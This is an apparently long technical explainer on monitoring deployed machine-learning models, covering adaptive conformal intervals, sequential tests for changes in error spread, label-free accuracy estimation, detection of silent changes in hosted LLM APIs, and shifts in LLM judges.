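A conformal prediction interval uses the same kind of score. To cover 90% of outcomes, it extends above and below the forecast by the 90th percentile of past absolute errors. If errors grow, the interval becomes too narrow.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the width after every case. Write α for the target share of misses, α_t for the share the method currently aims at, and err_t for a value that is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The update is

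α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises α_t by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

Suppose forecast errors are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 minutes, so the 90% interval is ±3.3 minutes. If the standard deviation rises to 3 minutes, that interval covers only 73% of outcomes. With a fixed set of reference errors, the method needs about 200 cases to widen the interval to about ±4.7 minutes and bring coverage back to 88%. The mean error has not changed, so the extra width reflects the increase in spread.

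The interval's width is a useful but ambiguous signal, because a new bias would widen the interval just as a greater spread of errors would. The worst 10% of errors could also become much larger without affecting the width. A larger step size makes the width respond faster to changes but fluctuate more when nothing has changed.

The share of misses over T cases is guaranteed to be within (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ) of the target, whatever happens to the data. With the settings above, this margin is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than usual because it concerns only the average over the whole stream. Coverage of 95% in calm periods and 85% in equally long turbulent ones would satisfy it, even though users need reliable intervals most in the turbulent periods.

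In practice, the method did better than this guarantee requires. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 shares with a model related to Engle's ARCH. With fixed settings, coverage was far from 90% for long periods for four of the shares, including that of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method kept coverage close to 90% for all 12.

The adaptive update's success depended on the score. The researchers divided each error by the volatility the model predicted, which made errors from calm and turbulent periods comparable. Without this step, coverage swung much more widely. An operator who can partly predict changes in the spread of errors should therefore build those predictions into the score and use the adaptive update for what remains. Gibbs and Candès leave open how to handle correct answers that arrive late.

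### Detecting a change in variance

Most sequential monitors track an average loss, so whether they can detect a change in the spread of errors depends on the loss used. With a yes-or-no loss, they track only the error rate, so they would miss the earlier example in which five updates harmed a tenth of users but left the average error rate unchanged.

A separate test for each group could detect that change. With 100 groups, the operator can split the original dollar equally among 100 gamblers and raise an alarm when their combined money reaches $20. If the change affects only one group, its gambler may have to multiply her one-cent stake by 2,000 instead of 20. That takes about 2.5 times as many cases from her group, but the overall false alarm limit stays at 5%.

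When the loss is squared error, the monitor responds to variance and bias together. The operator can tell them apart by running a second test on the signed errors and splitting the false alarm allowance between the two tests.

A tail indicator is a loss of 1 for errors above a chosen size and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example of routine and hard cases, a shift towards hard cases raised the frequency of errors larger than 6 from 1 in 150 to 1 in 37. A gambler using the best bet would detect this increase after about 200 cases on average. The indicator is 1 for an error of 7 and also for an error of 70, so it measures how often large errors happen but not how large they are.

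Yes-or-no losses and tail indicators are bounded, as Podkopaev and Ramdas's method requires. Squared errors are bounded only if outcomes and forecasts are, an assumption that may be reasonable for rainfall but not for financial losses. Without a bound, a very rare and enormous loss could dominate the true average yet never appear in the data. Chugg and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* that bounded data also allow a confidence sequence to adapt to the unknown variance using only the known range.

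An operator can cap the squared error, for example at 100, but then an error of 50 counts no more than an error of 10. *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (Mineiro, 2022) presents an alternative method for losses that are never negative but can be extremely large. The method gives only a lower bound on the risk, which is enough to raise an alarm if the operator sets a fixed limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas's comparison needs an upper bound on the risk before deployment, which this method cannot provide.

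A monitor can also track the variance itself. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2025) constructs confidence sequences for the variance from each value's squared distance to a running mean of earlier values. The method assumes bounded data with a constant mean and variance. If the lower bound rises above the old variance, the operator has evidence that the variance has increased or the mean has drifted.

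Another option is to compare whole distributions. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix does this in canary releases, using tests that developers can monitor continuously. The tests can detect a difference in spread even when the averages match. Netflix uses them for software performance, but an operator could apply them to the errors of two model versions running side by side.

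WATCH can also respond to changes in the spread of errors. If its score is the absolute error and the standard deviation of normally distributed errors rises from 2 to 3, the share of p-values below 0.05 rises from 5% to 19%. The p-values depend only on how the errors rank, so the errors don't have to be bounded.

However, by design, WATCH may not raise an alarm when a change in the mix of inputs increases the spread of errors. In the routine and hard example, the error variance more than doubled, but the relation between inputs and answers stayed the same. If WATCH reweighted the reference cases correctly, it would widen the prediction intervals and be unlikely to raise an alarm. An operator who wants to detect that increase also has to monitor the width of the intervals.

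### When the model changes during monitoring

The false alarm limit can still hold after an update, but it then applies to the average risk across versions, not the current version's risk. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to models that keep updating themselves on incoming data. It calculates the running risk from the loss of whichever version handled each case. If an old version had an error rate of 4% over 9,000 cases and a new one has a rate of 14% over the next 1,000, the running risk is only 5%.

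Restarting the test after each update avoids this, but each new test can raise another false alarm. With monthly updates and a 5% limit on each test, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 46%. Dividing the 5% equally among the 12 tests raises the gambler's target from $20 to $240, which makes detection take about 80% longer. That is a modest delay in exchange for a separate test of every version. Keeping the original version's risk as the reference also guards against the bio-creep described earlier.

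WATCH needs more care because its reference scores come from the old version. Even a new version with smaller errors would produce unusual scores and could trigger an alarm. The operator can recalculate the scores by running the new version on the reference cases, but only if developers did not train it on those cases. Otherwise its errors on them will be unusually small, and ordinary errors on new cases will look like a problem.

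Adaptive conformal inference's long-run coverage guarantee still holds after a model update because it assumes nothing about the model or the data. Coverage can still be poor for the first few hundred cases after an update that makes errors more scattered. Recording the model version next to the interval width lets the operator see whether a lasting jump in width coincides with an update. Such a jump is evidence that typical errors have grown, though the environment may have changed at the same time.

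## Monitoring when correct answers are late or missing

Control charts and most sequential tests need correct answers, which can arrive too late to help. A breast-screening program, for example, may not learn for years that its software missed a cancer. Until then, the operator has only the new inputs, the model's outputs and some older cases with known answers. Any estimate of current errors from these data depends on an assumption the operator can't fully check without new answers.

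### Comparing recent inputs with old ones

The least direct method tests whether the inputs have changed, without measuring errors. The operator compares a sample of recent inputs with a reference sample from a period when the system worked well, to see whether the two come from the same distribution. With images, one way to do this is to train a separate classifier to tell recent inputs from reference ones. If it does better than guessing on inputs it wasn't trained on, the samples differ.

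*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) tested this on 130,486 photographs of the retina. The researchers trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and simulated shifts by restricting the recent sample to one kind of patient or image. The false alarm rate was about 5%. The table shows how many images the classifier-based test needed from each period.

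| Recent sample contains only | Training images | Test images | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of merely adequate quality | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Latin American patients, the largest group | 2,000 | 500 | Nearly 100% |
| Women | 30,000 | 500 | 79% |
| Images too poor to interpret | 100 | 50 | 100% |

The test was much weaker with small samples. With 1,000 training images, it detected the shift to adequate-quality images 81% of the time from 100 test images, but only 14% of the time from 10. Two other tests, one based on a learned measure of distance and one on the grading model's own outputs, did worse overall, and neither could detect the shift to women.

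These detection rates don't indicate how harmful a shift is. The grading model caught 66% of the women and 66% of the men whose disease was serious enough for a referral, so a shift to female patients would leave that figure unchanged. A shift to patients with other conditions would lower the accuracy of referral decisions from 94% to 90% but raise the share of serious cases caught from 66% to 82%. That share also ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, so a change in the ethnic mix of patients could change how errors are spread, though the study did not measure this.

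An input test gives the same result for every model that receives the same inputs, but Vela and colleagues found that one model can fail where another stays accurate. In large services, trivial changes can also trigger alarms. Suppose users' average age rises from 50.0 to 50.1, with a standard deviation of 15 years. With a million users in each sample, the difference is 4.7 standard errors, but it is unlikely to affect any model much.

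*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an alarm with several possible causes. A website uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and page visits by younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers could explain the drop and would be harmless. A competitor's sale could also explain it and could make the model wrong, while a fault in the data feed could corrupt the model's inputs. The input test alone can't distinguish between these causes.

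Input tests can also miss a harmful change completely. When interest rates rise, the same flats may come onto the market at different prices. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why no method based only on inputs can detect such pure concept drift. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of anything calculated from them. That includes an unchanged model's outputs and confidence, so the methods below can't detect this kind of drift either.

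### Comparing output scores

The model's outputs are more closely related to its errors than the inputs are, because they reflect how the model responds to those inputs. Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, monitored software that scores mammograms from 1 (low suspicion) to 10 (high suspicion). They collected 36,581 records from four US centers and counted how often each score appeared. They then calculated the correlation between these ten counts and the counts from a pre-release evaluation, matched to each center's software version, image type and equipment manufacturer.

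Over the whole period, the correlations ranged from 0.975 to 0.998. When the researchers deliberately used a mismatched reference, the correlations fell to between 0.364 and 0.825. They concluded that the software was behaving as expected and proposed investigating any correlation below 0.95. However, one center's lowest monthly correlation was 0.923, which would have required an investigation under this rule. They chose the limit using the same data, so its false alarm rate on new data is unknown.

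Scores can be wrong even when their distribution looks the same as usual. If the software started giving high scores just as often but to the wrong patients, the correlation would stay at 1. The correlation also doesn't measure how far scores have moved, so Aguilar and colleagues add the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They single out a move from scores above 7 to scores below 4 as dangerous, because it could mean missed cancers.

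### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer, and an operator can average these probabilities to estimate accuracy. If a model's confidence in five answers is 95%, 90%, 85%, 70% and 60%, the average is 80%, so the operator would expect four of the five to be right.

This calculation assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and so on. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) shows that the average is an unbiased estimate of accuracy if the calibration holds for current cases. The same is true within each predicted class, so an operator who averages each class separately could notice errors moving from one class to another even when overall accuracy stays the same.

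Covariate shift alone can break calibration. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on a group of cases, half of them routine and half hard. It is right on 98% of the routine cases and 82% of the hard ones, so its average accuracy matches its confidence. If hard cases grow to 80% of the group, accuracy falls to about 85%, but the reported confidence stays at 90%. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that such miscalibration is frequent under covariate shift.

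The resulting estimates are usually too optimistic. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), estimates from plain confidence consistently exceeded actual performance because neural networks tend to be overconfident. The paper's method combines several measures of confidence to reduce this overestimation. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) also finds overestimates under shift. Their size depended on how much the mix of predicted classes had changed.

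An operator who relies on a model's confidence can also miss most of the variation in its error rate between periods. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) reports an experiment with a model trained on Telegram data from January and left unchanged until May. Its true error rate rose from 13.4% to 34.6%. Its average uncertainty (1 minus its confidence), which should match the error rate, rose only from 21.2% to 24.2%. Across the five months, the standard deviation was about 7 percentage points for the true error rate and about 1 point for the average uncertainty. A second model, trained on Reddit data from 2019, showed a similar gap over five years.

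Concept drift makes late or missing correct answers a bigger problem. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that when drift occurs, a model may stay confident in answers that have become wrong.

An operator can reweight older cases with known answers to match the current mix of inputs, as WATCH does, which avoids relying on confidence. Applying these weights to squared errors can estimate a change in spread. In the earlier example of routine and hard cases, the estimated error variance would rise from 1.75 to 4.0, the correct value, without requiring correct answers for the new cases.

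*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that this method assumes the relation between inputs and answers has not changed. The reference sample must also contain every type of case that now arrives. In the same example, a reference sample of 1,000 cases would contain only 50 hard ones, but they would account for 80% of the estimated variance, so a few unusual errors among them could distort the result.

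*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method for gradual shifts. The method matches each period's inputs with similar ones from the period before, which links current cases step by step to the original labelled ones. It also estimates the uncertainty and triggers a request for new labels when that becomes too high. The matching can fail after a sudden change because the new inputs may have no close match in the previous period.

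### Models that predict their own error variance

Some models for numerical forecasts output both a prediction μ and a variance σ² for each case. Developers usually train them to minimize

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

where y is the correct answer. The first term penalizes a large predicted variance, and the second penalizes errors that are large compared with the predicted variance. For a group of similar cases with a mean squared error of 9, the total is lowest when σ² = 9.

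These predictions estimate heteroscedasticity directly. In the example of routine and hard cases, if a model correctly predicted variances of 1 and 16, its predictions would show the increase in spread as soon as the mix of cases changed. They would not show an increase in noise that left the inputs unchanged.

Averaging several such models can also reveal unfamiliar inputs. The combined variance is the average of the models' σ² plus the variance of their predictions μ, as in the law of total variance. The second term grows when the models disagree.

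Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested how reliable predicted variances and related methods remain under shift. Each model took an image as input and predicted a number, with an interval meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. The researchers first calibrated all the intervals on unshifted data.

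Without a shift, coverage was very close to 90% for all five basic methods. In one test, models trained to count cells in images with 50 to 150 cells then received images with 1 to 200. Coverage by a group of five variance-predicting models fell to about 59%. If the errors were normally distributed, that coverage implies they were typically about twice as large as the models predicted.

None of the five methods reached 90% coverage on any of the six real-world datasets. On satellite images from new African countries, used to predict wealth, coverage was only slightly too low. On tissue images from a different hospital, most methods covered between 55% and 70% of answers. Some further methods declined to answer when an image looked unusual. The best of these did better than the others but were still overconfident in many cases.

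Low coverage shows that errors have grown beyond the predicted spread, but does not separate variance from bias. The cell-counting models were trained on images with at most 150 cells, so they may simply have undercounted the cells in fuller images. An operator would need correct answers to check whether they did.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a newer approach that trains a model on artificial shifts and lets its uncertainty depend on the new inputs. In tests on three small numerical datasets, this approach had the lowest average prediction error of the methods compared, but that result does not show whether its predicted variances matched the actual ones.

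### Detecting harmful shifts with a second model

Another approach is to train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model to adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test to cases where correct answers are unavailable. This method needs true labels only before the system is in use, unlike the prediction-powered monitoring described earlier, which needs a few during use.

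The method doesn't require precise predictions of error. It uses older labelled cases to set two thresholds, one above which an actual error counts as large and one above which a predicted error is flagged. The monitor then tracks the share of flagged cases. Suppose 12% of the older cases have large errors. The estimator flags 10% of the older cases, and 2 of those 10 percentage points are false flags. If it later flags 20% of new cases, the monitor subtracts the same 2 points and estimates that at least 18% have large errors. It raises an alarm if this estimate is still above 12% after allowing for sampling error and a tolerance.

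A more sensitive version compares the 18% with the 8% of reference cases that the estimator correctly flagged. Both versions limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but only if the share of all cases that are falsely flagged has not risen. In the example, if a fifth of flags are still false after the shift, that share has doubled to 4% and the assumption fails. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic tests.

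Like the tail indicators described earlier, the method can detect that large errors have become more common even if the average error has not changed.

In experiments with thousands of artificial shifts, the more sensitive version detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor, which put predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful if the same type of monitor would have raised an alarm using the true errors, so the set of harmful shifts differed between the two monitors and their results are not exactly comparable.

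A harder test used US census data from different states and years. The new method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, while the simpler monitor detected 1%. About 2% of the new method's alarms were false, and its alarms came on average about 430 cases after the shift began. Because it missed about half of the harmful shifts, a lack of alarms is weak evidence that errors have not grown.

Disagreement between models may also be a warning sign. In the underspecification experiments described earlier, copies of an image classifier disagreed far more often on unusual photographs, where they also made more errors. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a disagreement-based monitor that is designed to ignore harmless shifts and does not need the training data once the system is in use. The monitor's detection rates varied noticeably between runs, so it needs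 careful tuning.

### How fast inputs move and how sensitive the model is

Input drift matters more when a model responds strongly to the inputs that are changing. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, turned this idea into a limit on how much a frozen model's average loss can vary over time. Write r(t) for the average loss at time t, X_t for the inputs and Ẋ_t for the speed and direction in which they are moving. The Jacobian, J, lists how much the model's output changes when each input changes slightly. Over a period of length T,

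Var(r) ≤ (β²T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E‖J(X_t)Ẋ_t‖² dt

The left side is the variance of the average loss over time. The product on the right measures how fast the model's output changes as the inputs move, and β limits how much the loss can change per unit change in the output.

Suppose β is 1 and the output changes by 0.1 a month for 10 months. The bound is (10/π²) × 10 × 0.01, or about 0.101. If the loss rose by 0.1 every month, its variance over time would be about 0.083, close to the bound. Halving either the speed of the inputs or the model's sensitivity would divide the bound by four.

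The bound assumes that inputs move gradually and that the expected loss changes smoothly along their path. Slowly drifting sensors fit this better than a hospital that suddenly replaces its cameras. The bound also assumes that the loss changes only as fast as the model's output allows. This can fail under pure covariate shift, because inputs may move to a region where the correct answers differ but the model's output does not. Landers simulated this with 400 models trained to be insensitive to the drift, and the bound failed for all of them. He gives a second bound with a term for this effect, but to calculate it one must know how the correct answers depend on the inputs. Neither bound covers concept drift.

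Landers also proposes a monitoring score, the squared speed of the inputs multiplied by the model's squared sensitivity in the direction they are moving. He tested it on air-quality sensors and on electricity use in the Moroccan city of Tetouan. The score, averaged over two or three periods, had a modest correlation of 0.31 to 0.35 with the squared change in loss in the next period. The electricity data covered only six months.

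The same idea can guide training. In a test with gas sensors, making the model less sensitive to the expected drift cut the variance of the average loss between batches from 0.65 to 0.34 and raised accuracy from 58% to 68%. Making it less sensitive to changes in every direction cut the variance to 0.02 but lowered accuracy to 50%. These variances measure how the average loss changed over time, not how errors were scattered within a batch.

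### Detecting changes in hosted models

A provider may change a model or its serving system without telling the customers who use it through the provider's interface. Customers can check for changes by sending the same prompts at regular intervals and comparing the responses statistically. They need several responses from each period because a language model's answers vary even when nothing has changed.

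An early study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT's models. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist then at Princeton, suggested that GPT-4's ability had probably not changed. The model may never have tested whether numbers were prime, and an update may have switched its usual answer from "yes" to "no".

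If so, a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes would have shown about 50% accuracy in both months, with the errors moving from non-primes to primes. That shift would still matter to users, but the reported fall greatly exaggerates any loss of ability. The study also compared openly different versions, so it did not test for silent changes.

More recent methods check responses for any change without grading them. *You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of text from two dates, using a test that measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The method can also detect hidden instructions added to a prompt and changes in a mixture of models.

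Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use even less text. They send the single letter "x", request one token and record the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests even when the model has not changed, so they average the logarithm of each token's probability over several requests and compare the averages from two periods. They then shuffle the responses between the periods many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference.

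Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method called B3IT that uses only a model's output, because only 23% of the hosted models they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned probabilities. B3IT searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer. Even with deliberate randomness turned off, the model's answer to such a prompt alternates between the two, and a tiny change to the model can make it give the same one every time.

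B3IT first collects 50 responses to each of five such prompts, then three responses to each at every check. If an unchanged model picks either token with equal probability, three responses to one prompt will all match 25% of the time. The chance that this happens for all five prompts is about 0.1%.

Both studies tested their methods on small open models that the researchers had altered slightly. The detection score below is the probability that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The studies used different sets of models and alterations, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

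| Study | Method | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 2025 | 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| 2025 | Comparison of longer responses | 0.67 | $146 |
| 2026 | B3IT | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 2026 | Comparison of longer responses, randomness off | 0.88 | $67 |

The researchers also monitored commercial services. The probability method found 37 suspected changes in 189 hosted models over more than four months, or 0.86 per model per year of monitoring. Of these, 34 affected models with published parameters, which users might expect to be stable. Two providers replied to questions but would not share details, so most of these changes remain unconfirmed. B3IT checked 53 hosted models daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One is confirmed by the public change log of Together AI, a provider that had redirected requests for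 a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

These methods don't measure errors, so a detected change may be harmless. In one case, the decoded tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. A provider could also recognize the test prompts and treat them differently. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests there more expensive.

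Faults that affect only a few users are especially hard to find this way. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, a customer who sent one independent test request an hour would have had only an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server in a day. One odd response would barely have changed the daily average. With sticky routing, the test account might never have reached a wrong server while other users reached one repeatedly.

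To learn whether a change affected errors, a customer can ask test questions with known answers, repeating each one several times before and after the change. This measures the average error rate and how much answers to the same question vary, but only for those questions. Running the full test constantly is too expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day for about $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days. The cheaper methods can run every hour and show when to repeat the full test.

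## Finding the cause of a change and responding to it

When a monitor raises an alarm, the operator knows that the system's errors have changed but often doesn't know why. The right response depends on the cause. Undoing an update will not help if customers have started asking for something new, and retraining will not repair a broken data feed.

### Running both versions on both sets of data

An operator who has kept the old version, and who has cases with known answers from before and after the change, can run each version on each set of cases. Suppose the error variances are:

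| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| New version | 4.4 | 7.0 |

The variance that users experience has risen from 4.0 to 7.0. Moving the old version to the new data adds 5.0 − 4.0 = 1.0, which is the effect of the environment alone. Replacing the version on the old data adds 4.4 − 4.0 = 0.4, the effect of the model alone. If these effects simply added up, the new version would have a variance of 5.4 on the new data. The combination of new version and new data adds the rest:

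7.0 − 5.0 − 4.4 + 4.0 = 1.6

More than half of the increase therefore comes from how the new version handles the new cases. Underspecification, described earlier, can produce this pattern. A test on old data before release would have shown only the 0.4.

How to split the 1.6 between the two causes is a matter of convention. An analyst who changes the data first attributes 1.0 to the environment and 2.0 to the update, while one who changes the version first attributes 2.6 to the environment and 0.4 to the update. The useful comparison for an operator deciding whether to undo the update is between the two versions on current data, where going back would lower the variance from 7.0 to 5.0.

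The table needs a fair number of cases. If each variance is calculated from 1,000 normally distributed errors, the 1.0 for the environment has a standard error of about 0.29. The standard error of the 0.4 for the model would be about 0.27 if the versions ran on separate cases, which is too large to establish an effect. It falls to about 0.12 if they run on the same cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The operator should make the same table for the mean error, since a change may add bias as well as scatter.

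The comparison can mislead if developers trained the new version on the old data. Suppose this lowers its measured variance on those cases from 4.4 to 3.4. The update then appears to reduce the variance by 0.6, and the combination appears to add 2.6. The operator would wrongly conclude that the new version is better under familiar conditions. Developers can prevent this by setting aside a random sample of cases from each period and never training on them.

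A deployed model can also influence the outcomes that the operator uses to judge it. If a hospital acts on the new version's warnings while the old version runs unseen in the background, successful treatment can make a correct warning from the new version look like an error and the old version's failure to warn look correct. Randomly assigning patients to the two versions, as in a canary release, removes this bias against the new version, though treatment still makes some correct warnings from both look like errors. Random assignment works less well for traffic forecasts, because drivers who receive different forecasts share the same roads. The operator would have to assign whole cities or weeks to one version or the other.

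The table also counts the model and its serving system as one unit. An engineer who replayed old requests directly to the model's parameters would have missed Anthropic's routing bug, so old requests have to be replayed through the production system. The provider of a hosted model may also have withdrawn the old version. Customers who saved its outputs on the old cases can still calculate 4.0, 4.4 and 7.0, but not 5.0, so they cannot separate the environment's effect from the combination's.

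### Population changes and faults in the data

New data can differ from old data because the world has changed or because the recording software has. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, published in October 2026, illustrates the difference with a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. If the software fails to match some users with their listening records, it fills in zeros, so their recorded activity also falls, but they are no more likely to leave.

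A fault that causes missing data can widen the spread of errors without causing bias. Suppose a forecast gives a weight of 0.5 to a feature whose standard deviation is 6, and the software replaces missing values with the average. Each affected forecast gains an error with mean zero and variance 0.5² × 6² = 9. If the fault affects a random quarter of the records, an error variance of 4 rises to 4 + 0.25 × 9 = 6.25.

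Methods that estimate performance without new labels usually assume one kind of change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* tested two of these methods on the subscription data. Reweighting older cases, described earlier, assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport, as the paper uses it, pairs new cases with old ones and gives them the old cases' known outcomes, which assumes that only the way the data are recorded has changed. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the model's F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of departing users the model caught with the share of its warnings that were right.

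| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records became zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption held and did worse than assuming no change when it didn't.

The paper's method reproduces both kinds of change in older cases with known answers. For example, if the software's logs show that age is missing from 60% of current records, the operator deletes age from older records at the same rate and fills the gaps as the live software does. The operator then reweights the older cases to match the current population, using only features that the fault did not touch. Running the model on the altered cases gives an estimate of its current performance. Repeating the test with only one fault repaired estimates how much that repair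 would improve performance.

Tests of this method used 12 public datasets and three that follow events over time: subscriptions, trip durations and loan defaults. They covered three types of model and six kinds of simulated fault, including missing fields, out-of-date records and changed calculations. Reproducing both changes usually gave the best estimates. With missing values in the subscription data, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting, 6.3 for optimal transport and 13.5 for assuming no change. One exception was the F1 score on loan defaults with missing values, where assuming no change worked best.

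Reweighting also improved every reported estimate of what a repair would gain. When calculations had changed in the loan data, reproducing only the fault gave estimates of the accuracy gain that were off by 1.3 points on average. Reproducing the population change as well reduced this error to 0.6 points.

The researchers introduced five faults in a 12-week example with the subscription model, where correct answers arrived after 37 days. In week 6, the software failed to find the profiles of a substantial share of users, but repairing this would have helped little. Correcting a changed table of payment types would have helped the most. In week 12, restoring out-of-date activity records would have lowered the F1 score. The size of a fault is therefore a poor guide to whether it should be repaired first. The method also missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of users leaving almost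 doubled.

These tests were easier than real use, because the researchers created the faults and, in the main experiments, assumed that the operator had identified them all. When four faults occurred together, the estimates were less accurate if the operator had identified fewer of them. The results also concern average performance, and even the root mean squared error reported for trip durations mixes bias with variance. An operator could calculate the error variance from the same altered and reweighted cases, but the paper does not test how accurate that calculation would be.

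### When the judge changes

Many tasks given to language models have no single correct answer, so operators often use another language model, called a judge, to score the outputs. An apparent change in the system's errors may then come from a change in the judge. Suppose the system's errors have a variance of 4 and the judge's errors, which are independent of them, have a variance of 1. The measured variance is 5. If the errors of a new version of the judge have a variance of 2, the measured variance rises to 6 even though the system has not changed.

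*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a judge can change. Its developer may update the underlying model, or the operator may revise the scoring instructions or recalibrate the judge on new human labels. The paper cites an audit of medical note-writing software in which changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

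New versions of an LLM judge commonly shift the average score. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. All five changes made the grading harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that switched judges between two classes could mistake such a shift for a real difference between the students. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest required about 100 essays. One model became unavailable partway through the study, so an operator should save a judge's scores while it is still available.

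Those results concern the average, but a new judge can also change the spread. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score research proposals. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and it could tell flawed proposals from sound ones when asked to list defects. It failed only at turning its assessments into scores. An operator charting these scores would see the spread shrink and might think the system had become more consistent.

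Zhang and Yang match the remedy to how scores change when a new judge model replaces an old one. If all scores shift by a similar amount, the operator can convert the old scores to the new scale. If the ranking changes, no conversion can restore it, and the new judge has to score the old items again. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the operator should not use it for that task. In their tests, converting the scores could correct the average but accounted for less than 8% of the variation between items. They propose an audit of about 200 calls to the judge to tell these cases apart. They set the audit's thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the audit then gave the expected diagnosis for two more pairs of commercial models.

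*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) builds a similar check into continuous monitoring. One sequential test tracks the scores of live outputs. The current judge also regularly re-scores a fixed set of cases that people have already labelled, and a second sequential test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. Because the cases and labels never change, a lasting change in the gap must come from the judge. If the second test raises an alarm before the first, or within a set number of cases after the first test's alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge.

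Li tested this method by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 on a second dataset. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test on recent cases, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li's method has two limits. If the system and the judge change together, it identifies only the judge as the cause. It also tests the average gap, so it would miss a judge that became too generous to some outputs and equally harsh to others. Tracking the squared gap as well would cover that case.

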